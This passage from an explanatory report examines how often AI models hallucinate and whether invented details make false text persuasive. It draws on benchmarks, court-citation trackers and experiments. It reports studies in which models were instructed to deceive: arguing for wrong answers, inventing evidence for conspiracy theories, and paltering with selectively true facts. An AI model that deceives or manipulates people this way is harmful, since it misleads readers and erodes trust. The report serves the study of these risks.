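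This standard is stricter than truth. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims are false. The program also makes mistakes. Two people checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the program agreed with their consensus on 97% of the references but only 88% of the content. (The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content.)

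Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the program checks each one as a whole and flags it if any part installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall score averages three rates per claim and one rate per answer, so it is good enough for comparing models but has no simple meaning of its own.

Fan and colleagues tested 17 configurations of models, and the averages ranged from 30.2% to 85.1%. Only two models took the test both with and without web search:

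| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average hallucination rate for both models, and halved it for Claude. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT on legal questions and by 3.3 points for Claude on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so differences this small could easily be chance. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

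Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false accounts of real ones. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. A reader who checks only that each source exists would miss most of these errors. GPT retrieved more research papers and Claude more encyclopedia pages, which probably explains why Claude did better. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

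Models also repeat earlier mistakes. Each answer is based on the whole conversation, including any previous errors, and 3–20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in the subjects with citations, but fell in programming, where follow-ups tended to be narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates as low as about 1% without web search. GPT-5 Thinking, also without search, had a rate of 65% on HalluHard, which has more obscure questions and counts unsupported citations as well as false statements. A false story that imitates a specialist report with references is therefore especially likely to contain accidental errors.

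Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about works the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to invent answers about the obscure real works than about the made-up ones, on which they abstained more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers fits this pattern.

### Staying faithful to a supplied document

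In another kind of test, the model summarizes a document or answers questions from it, and a checker compares the output with that document alone. The software company Vectara has run a summarization leaderboard since 2023, using its own hallucination-detection model, HHEM. Vectara later switched to a harder set of documents because the leading models had similar scores.

One might expect a model with the right text in front of it to make no errors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

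Google's FACTS benchmark tests the same models with a document, from memory and with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these accuracy scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory only | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

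GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Gemini when working from a document but about 21 points lower when answering from memory. Claude trailed Gemini by 7 points with a document and by 46 from memory. Scores from memory depend on how many facts a model has stored and how willing it is to guess. With a document, the model only has to read carefully and avoid adding anything. Extra knowledge can even lower its score, because a model that corrects an error in the document fails the test.

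Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because the model is told to keep to the document. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure a general tendency to invent. It matters less to someone choosing a model to summarize contracts, because that task also requires the model to follow an instruction to keep to the document.

### What developers measure

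Developers can see how people use their chatbots, so they are best placed to measure errors in everyday use, but the figures they publish are harder to interpret than they look.

OpenAI came fairly close to measuring an everyday error rate in December 2025, when it tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, which cites OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%.

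These numbers show the same gap as the example of 2% false claims. If errors were independent and all major, GPT-5.2's two rates would imply about seven claims per response. If responses typically contained more claims than that, either the errors clustered or many were minor.

OpenAI's later figures are less informative about ordinary use. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records the company's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. This is a relative reduction, so it could describe a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

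OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucination using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, OpenAI expects error rates in everyday use to be much lower.

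If some of the reported errors were Sol's own, the selection would also make the test harder on Sol than on Astra. Users can report only the errors they notice, so the set will underrepresent plausible inventions that nobody thinks to check. User surveys cannot easily fill this gap. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on how reliable people judge a chatbot's answers to be, but they stress that nobody has yet compared its scores with an objective measure of hallucination.

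OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". It does not define the rate or state whether the benchmark is the test on reported errors. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) shows from archived copies of the page that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and were back at their original values by the next day. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones.

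OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. But a variation of a few points is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives barely any detail about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how much of the difference between 4.2% and 2% might be due to chance.

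### The same questions every day

Outsiders can also test chatbots by using them as the public does. Fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they graded by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

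Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive civic topics. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few answers also changed from one day to the next, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

A model that states an outdated benefit rule is wrong, but it did not invent the rule, which was once true. A model that abstains more reliably on unknown facts might still make this error, because it has an answer and no sign that the answer is out of date. Asking the questions daily for 70 days exposes inconsistency that a single test would miss. But there were only 22 questions, and Full Fact chose them for their public importance, so the results can't give an error rate for everything people ask.

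Chatbots did worse on falsehoods in circulation than on civic questions. In an analysis of fake images and false claims about wars and the royal family, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. One possible reason for the difference is that official sources have covered voter ID for years, while at first the only posts about a new fake may come from people who believe it.

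### Invented references and court cases

References are easy to invent and easy to check, so they account for much of the public evidence of hallucination. HalluHard gives some idea of the risk of using a model to draft research or consultancy reports. Even with web search, about 7% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had a faulty reference. At that rate, a report with 30 such claims would have about two faulty references on average. A report on a well-documented subject should have fewer.

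Courts provide the longest public record. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court and tribunal decisions that deal with material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

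The list grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 1,545 when *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) appeared on 4 June. The company Vaquill AI reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States. Charlotin added just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in the first half of 2026. The pace stayed at about five a day until October, so the acceleration eDiscovery Today described seems to have stopped, at least for now.

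These totals can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If the number of such filings rose tenfold while the share containing an invented case fell by half, the number with invented cases would rise fivefold even though the tools had become more reliable.

The count also leaves out most of what happens before a decision. A model has to invent a case, the person filing has to miss it, an opponent or judge has to notice it, the court has to mention the problem in a decision, and Charlotin has to learn of it. A change at any of these steps alters the total. The list omits invented cases that a lawyer deletes before filing and those that no opponent or judge notices.

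eDiscovery Today considers whether people are simply getting better at identifying cases, and objects that better identification should also have turned up many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair argument against the idea that Charlotin has become better at searching. It is weaker against the idea that judges and opponents have become more suspicious. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, the decision from that year won't mention it, however thoroughly anyone searches now.

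Leading legal research tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33% in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). HalluHard takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from the same study, and the two models with web search had rates of 33.0% and 35.6% on its legal section. The similarity means little because HalluHard calculates its rates per claim, tests different models, and uses a different standard of support.

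Nor do these rates show how often courts receive invented cases, since lawyers can check a tool's answers before they file anything. The measures differ most in what they divide by:

| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book rate on AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | Questions the model did not answer correctly |
| Claim-by-claim rate | Unsupported claims | Claims checked |
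| Response-level rate | Responses with at least one error | All responses tested |
| Summarization rate | Summaries with unsupported content | All summaries tested |
| OpenAI's test on reported errors | Responses with any error | Responses in conversations where users had reported an error |
| Court-case tracker | Decisions about invented material | Nothing |

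## Do fabricated details make a text more believable?

An invented detail helps a deceiver only if readers accept it. Studies of how readers react to false text measure at least three things: whether readers notice the error, whether they believe the claim, and whether they trust the source more or less afterward. One outcome does not always predict another. Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Someone who doesn't notice the error might still doubt the title because they distrust chatbots in general, while someone who knows that chatbots make things up might use it anyway because it looks right.

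### Trivial details in court

Some of the most direct evidence on specific detail comes from mock trials in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had people read a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, with conflicting eyewitness accounts from the two sides. The relative amount of detail in the accounts affected both how credible the mock jurors found the witnesses and how much negligence they assigned to each party.

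In *Effects of detail in eyewitness testimony on decisions by mock jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) first had 50 people produce or rate examples of details. Another 283 people then read about a crime and a trial in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. Each witness gave typical details, atypical details or none. When only one witness gave details, participants rated that witness more favourably, whether the details were typical or atypical.

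Details don't always make an account more believable. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no statistically significant effect on judgments of honesty. It also cites a 1981 finding by Wells and Leippe that people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories of peripheral details. Jurors who treat such details as a sign of a good memory for faces may therefore be relying on a poor clue.

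A mock trial also differs from an article or a chatbot's answer in two relevant ways. The jurors in these experiments could compare a detailed account with a vaguer one, whereas the reader of a single false article usually has only that version. The jurors also couldn't look anything up. Online readers can, so a name or date that makes a story more convincing to a trusting reader could help a suspicious one expose it.

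### Small errors and large ones

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 participants questions with answers that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. Participants rated how accurate each answer was and could like, dislike or share it. They rated genuine answers as the most accurate, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. Likes and shares followed the same pattern.

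So readers noticed some of the errors, and they found small departures from the truth more believable than large ones. This does not show that detail makes a falsehood believable, because the answers also differed in how far they strayed from the truth. A minor hallucination may have been more believable because most of the text around it was correct.

Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning helped them detect hallucinations without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers, even though a general warning could have made people doubt everything equally.

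Other warnings have had less effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some also saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data. They measured trust in the chatbot separately from belief in the information, and the disclaimer had no significant effect. This may be because a remark about training data is less directly about the answer than a warning that the answer may be wrong.

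### A friendly tone

Tone can make a false answer more credible without any added facts. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got incorrect information back. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the claim was wildly wrong. Because no one received accurate information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling true from false or just more accepting of whatever they read.

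Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Participants had fact-checking tools, but some always checked and others never did, depending on characteristics of the user.

Liao and Sundar tried to encourage checking. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among those who clicked. When checking was optional, nearly half clicked. Part of the difference in trust in that group may be because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

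### Advisers that are always wrong

These experiments mostly measure reactions to a single answer, but people who use the same chatbot for months may learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and people got about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to use false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants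 and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

This table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participant's view before the last conversation | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
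| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to rely less on the bad adviser only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The bottom row is the most worrying, because these participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and nearly half changed their answer to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. The figures for unsure participants are less striking than they look, because Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

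Trust seems to start high and fall when people see evidence of mistakes, rather than build up slowly. In the second experiment, participants rated how often their adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the adviser that had been wrong in the first four conversations and 3.0 for the one that had been right. Participants had apparently noticed some difference, yet they followed both advisers equally often.

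People who noticed errors also could not tell where they came from. The adviser gave false information because it was instructed to, which Jones and Bergen (2024) call strategic deception in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. But participants in the first experiment who had seen it fail four times thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). A deceiver might benefit, because readers who catch a deliberate falsehood may mistake it for an ordinary chatbot error.

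Looking things up is an important defence against deception, but Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. The percentages therefore describe people who could argue with an adviser but couldn't look anything up. The participants in the first three experiments were also psychology students with little at stake in the puzzles they answered.

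### When the truth has an advantage

If readers could sense that a false argument was weaker, true claims should persuade them more often. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first experiment's final conversations, the adviser succeeded 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, but the difference was not significant. In participants' first conversations in the first two experiments, it succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones.

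Jones and colleagues then pooled data from all four experiments, using 677 conversations in which a participant disagreed with a language model and the model's record could not explain the result. True answers won 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The researchers estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

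Nearly all of that change came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success in misleading them fell from 82% to 60%. People who had been wrong were only slightly harder to correct when they were confident. So the advantage seems to come more from what readers already know than from a general ability to recognize false arguments.

A little of the advantage may also come from the models, which sometimes abandoned a false position mid-conversation but almost never a true one. When the researchers removed the 12 pooled conversations in which a model abandoned its position, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though its link with confidence grew stronger. The pooled analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

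If the theory of Kalai and colleagues is right, hallucinations occur mostly in obscure details. Few readers hold a confident belief about those details, so the people who read an accidental error there would usually be the kind who showed almost no preference for the truth. Readers who know the subject should be harder to fool.

### Does the detail do the work?

The third experiment compared a conversation with a single message stating that a certain answer was correct, without giving reasons. In the last round, the assigned answer was always false, and 42% of participants adopted it after a conversation, compared with 17% after the message alone. A substantive explanation was clearly more convincing than an unsupported claim.

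It was not equally useful to both sides, though. In the earlier rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with a bare message accepted it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. Conversation raised these figures to 81% and 48%. Elaboration helped false answers somewhat and true answers a great deal, which is awkward for the idea that a wealth of detail is especially valuable to a liar. (Advisers that argued for true answers in these rounds had also been right before. But participants without feedback had no direct way to know that.)

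Besides detail, a conversation adds reasons, calculations, flattery and a chance to reply. Jones and colleagues used another language model to label such features in the transcripts. When the adviser flattered the participant, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high, after allowing for the other features. Mathematics had no reliable association with success. Statements that were technically true but pointed towards the wrong answer did have a reliable association with success, although human coders often disagreed about which statements fitted that description. These associations don't establish causes. For example, the adviser may have flattered people because they were already starting to agree.

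In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either other participants or GPT-5, with the same instructions to persuade. GPT-5 wrote longer messages, with a median of 237 characters against 56 for the human advisers, and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. When the assigned answer in the last conversation was false, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 33%. The gap was smaller for true answers, at 78% and 65%.

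GPT-5 may have been more persuasive than the human advisers for reasons other than its longer, more technical messages. It also flattered people and acknowledged their views more often, and it probably knew more about the questions. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer that they had rejected in the initial quiz, succeeding only 26% of the time. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people are bad at arguing against their own judgment.

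In the transcripts, people included a false statement in 35% of conversations even when arguing for a true answer, compared with about 5% for language models. People tended to make up whole facts, while the models mostly got a detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument. In one puzzle, about whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size, the model repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest as about 0.15 mm, when it would be about 0.04 mm. Jones and colleagues don't know whether the facts people made up were honest mistakes or attempts to strengthen their case, and the experiment did not test whether the false statements made the arguments more convincing.

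*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) describes debates in which models used invented statistics and changed people's positions more than standard human arguments did. The debates were also personalized, so the invented statistics may not be what made the models more persuasive.

The mock trials come closest to isolating the effect of specific detail, but their witnesses were human. Liao and Sundar isolated conversational style, and Jones and colleagues isolated an adviser's record and the effect of feedback. None of these experiments varied only the number of invented specifics in a false text written by a model while keeping its length and tone the same. None compared invented specifics with true ones either. Readers who don't check can't tell a made-up date from a real one, so any benefit from detail probably comes from its being specific. If so,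 a deceiver could get much of the same benefit by surrounding a single falsehood with accurate details.

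## Does fabrication persuade, or is it the number of claims?

A persuader can add detail to an argument with true facts or invented ones. If people respond mainly to the amount of information, inventing facts helps only a persuader who has run out of true ones. If invented facts persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can make them fit the argument exactly, a model that invents freely has an advantage. Two large sets of experiments, one on British politics and the other on conspiracy theories, offer evidence on this, but their results seem at first to conflict.

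### More claims, more persuasion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change people's minds about 707 political issues. Their three studies collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

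A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.9. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to participants' moral values and drawing out their views before arguing were both less effective than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

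To see why facts worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

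The counts look sound. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its totals for 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the counts with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned.

It is less certain that the claims themselves caused the persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence might also make a model sound more expert or answer objections more directly. So 0.30 is a rough estimate of how much a claim adds to persuasion.

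### Less accuracy at the same time

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It gave 81% of them more than 50, the researchers' threshold for an accurate claim. But accuracy fell when models followed the instruction to use facts. In the third study, the figures changed as follows when a model received that instruction instead of one of the other seven:

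| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

All four models made more claims, became less accurate and persuaded more people. The instruction called for high-quality facts, so the inaccurate claims were not requested, and many were probably hallucinations. The theory of Kalai and colleagues may explain why, since a model that has to find 28 facts instead of nine will need more obscure ones, which it is more likely to get wrong.

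Grok-3's results show that making a large number of claims is not enough. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that, with the instruction to use facts, Grok made about 16 accurate and 19 inaccurate claims per conversation, while GPT-4.5 made about 16 accurate and six inaccurate ones. If every claim added 0.30 points, Grok's 13 extra inaccurate claims should have put it about four points ahead of GPT-4.5, but it was almost four points behind. Grok may argue less well, but the extra inaccurate claims did not make up for that.

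Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Training models to be persuasive also lowered their accuracy in some cases. Someone who tries only to persuade may therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to.

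### Telling a model to fabricate

Inaccurate claims could cause the extra persuasion or be a by-product of making so many claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told the magazine Science News.

The most direct test used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The researchers told it to use fabricated information in some conversations and gave it the usual instruction to use facts in others. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. It did not increase persuasion, which was 0.73 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .157).

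The instruction to fabricate made the model only slightly less accurate, though. Roughly a quarter of its claims were inaccurate under either instruction. If each conversation contained 20 claims, the instruction to fabricate would have replaced a true claim with a false one in only about half of the conversations. If a false claim raised persuasion by twice as much as a true one (0.60 points instead of 0.30), average persuasion would then have risen by just 0.15 points.

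The experiment could not have detected such a small rise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in persuasion ran from −1.74 to +0.28 points. Assuming 20 claims, the upper end would mean that a false claim raised persuasion by 0.56 points more than a true one, or nearly three times as much. The result is therefore evidence against a very large advantage for fabrication, but a moderate one remains possible.

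Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second test that used all their experimental conditions. They fitted an equation of the form

attitude change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

Here b is the change that goes with one more accurate claim, and b + c is the change that goes with one more inaccurate claim. If false claims persuaded better than true ones, c would be positive. It was negative in all four sets of conversations:

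| Conversations | b | c | b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 1.21 | −3.45 | −2.24 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 0.43 | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2 | 0.49 | −0.35 | 0.14 |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.01 |

In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no gain. The value of c was statistically significant in that study and in the first row, but not in the other two rows.

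These figures come from comparing different models and instructions, so they don't show what would happen if one model swapped a true claim for a false one. The first row includes very small models, one of which was accurate only 40% of the time. A model that weak probably argues badly in other ways too, which would make its false claims seem to hurt persuasion more than they do. The equation provides no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, but it can't rule out that they have some persuasive effect.

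### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most political issues, persuaders on either side can cite true facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, where the side promoting them has far fewer true facts to cite.

The researchers ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

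In the first two studies, the models had permission to invent evidence. The third study imposed a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims while persuading. These are the average changes in belief, with the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-check rated as false:

| Study | Model | Belief, arguing for | Belief, arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
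|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without most of its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with the truth constraint | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at promoting a theory as at discrediting it. The normal safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Participants rated the model's arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one.

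In Study 1, the truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. Arguing for a theory more often produced small changes, as if people had decided that it might have some truth to it.

### What the truth constraint removed

The truth constraint cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half, while the effect of arguing against one stayed near 11 points. GPT-4o could evidently avoid most falsehoods when told to. Most of the false claims in Study 2 therefore look like requested falsehoods, which the model produced because its instructions allowed them. The 4–6% that remained under the constraint may be closer to its rate of accidental error.

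Fabrication may not explain the whole difference between 11.9 and 4.55 points. Under the constraint, the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

In the remaining 85.2%, the model did argue for the theory and kept 64% of the effect from Study 2, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

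0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

which is close to the measured 4.55. Of the 7.35 points lost between the two studies, then, about three came from conversations in which the model failed to take the assigned side. At most about 4.3 points can be due to weaker arguments for the theory.

The lack of fabrications may not explain all of that 4.3 either. Under the constraint, the model had to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion, so it may have hedged more or mentioned facts on the other side. The model also in effect chose which theories to argue for, and may have dropped those with the least true support. If so, comparing the rest with all the theories in Study 2 is not quite fair.

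The participants in Study 3 were also recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in Study 2. The different sample is probably not the explanation, because arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately, and they label its results exploratory.

The model was worse at promoting theories in Study 3 than in Study 2, and a drop in the number of claims can't explain why. Conversations averaged 12.6 substantive, checkable claims in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3, counting both sides together, while the share of false claims fell sharply. This is the best evidence that fabrication can add persuasive power that the number of claims alone does not.

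### Misleading with true statements

Under the truth constraint, the model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false, even though the fact-check rated only 5.9% of its supporting claims as false. It did this partly by paltering, which here meant emphasizing facts that seemed suspicious and leaving out the context that would have explained them.

Most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate in the first two studies too. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations where the model was most accurate while promoting a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, not far below the overall averages. But the model may have been most accurate when a theory had some true facts to support it, so this doesn't show that it could have been as persuasive on every theory without fabricating claims.

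Methods for measuring hallucination don't detect paltering. A claim-by-claim checker like HalluHard's could find every claim supported and report a hallucination rate of zero, even if the conclusion is false. A reader who checks a few names and dates would also find nothing wrong.

### Newer models

For the fourth study, with 1,272 participants, Costello and colleagues used four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Each had its normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, the models behaved very differently:

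| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote far more. The four models averaged about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o. Length, general ability and the extra falsehoods could each have contributed to the larger change in beliefs.

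Among these three models, those with a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Claude's share was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it raised belief at least as much as either. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. But if fabrication were the main source of persuasive power, Claude should have raised belief the least.

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Nobody had given it a truth constraint, so its training must have produced this behaviour. A deceiver who relied on it would usually have got the opposite of what they asked for. The other three models show that such resistance was not standard in 2026, even among leading ones.

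### Corrections and public posts

Correction can reverse a belief that a model has strengthened with false evidence. After each conversation that promoted a theory, participants learned that the model might have used false information. They then talked to another model that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. In Study 2, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about three points below its starting level. One participant's confidence in a theory about aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99% during the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

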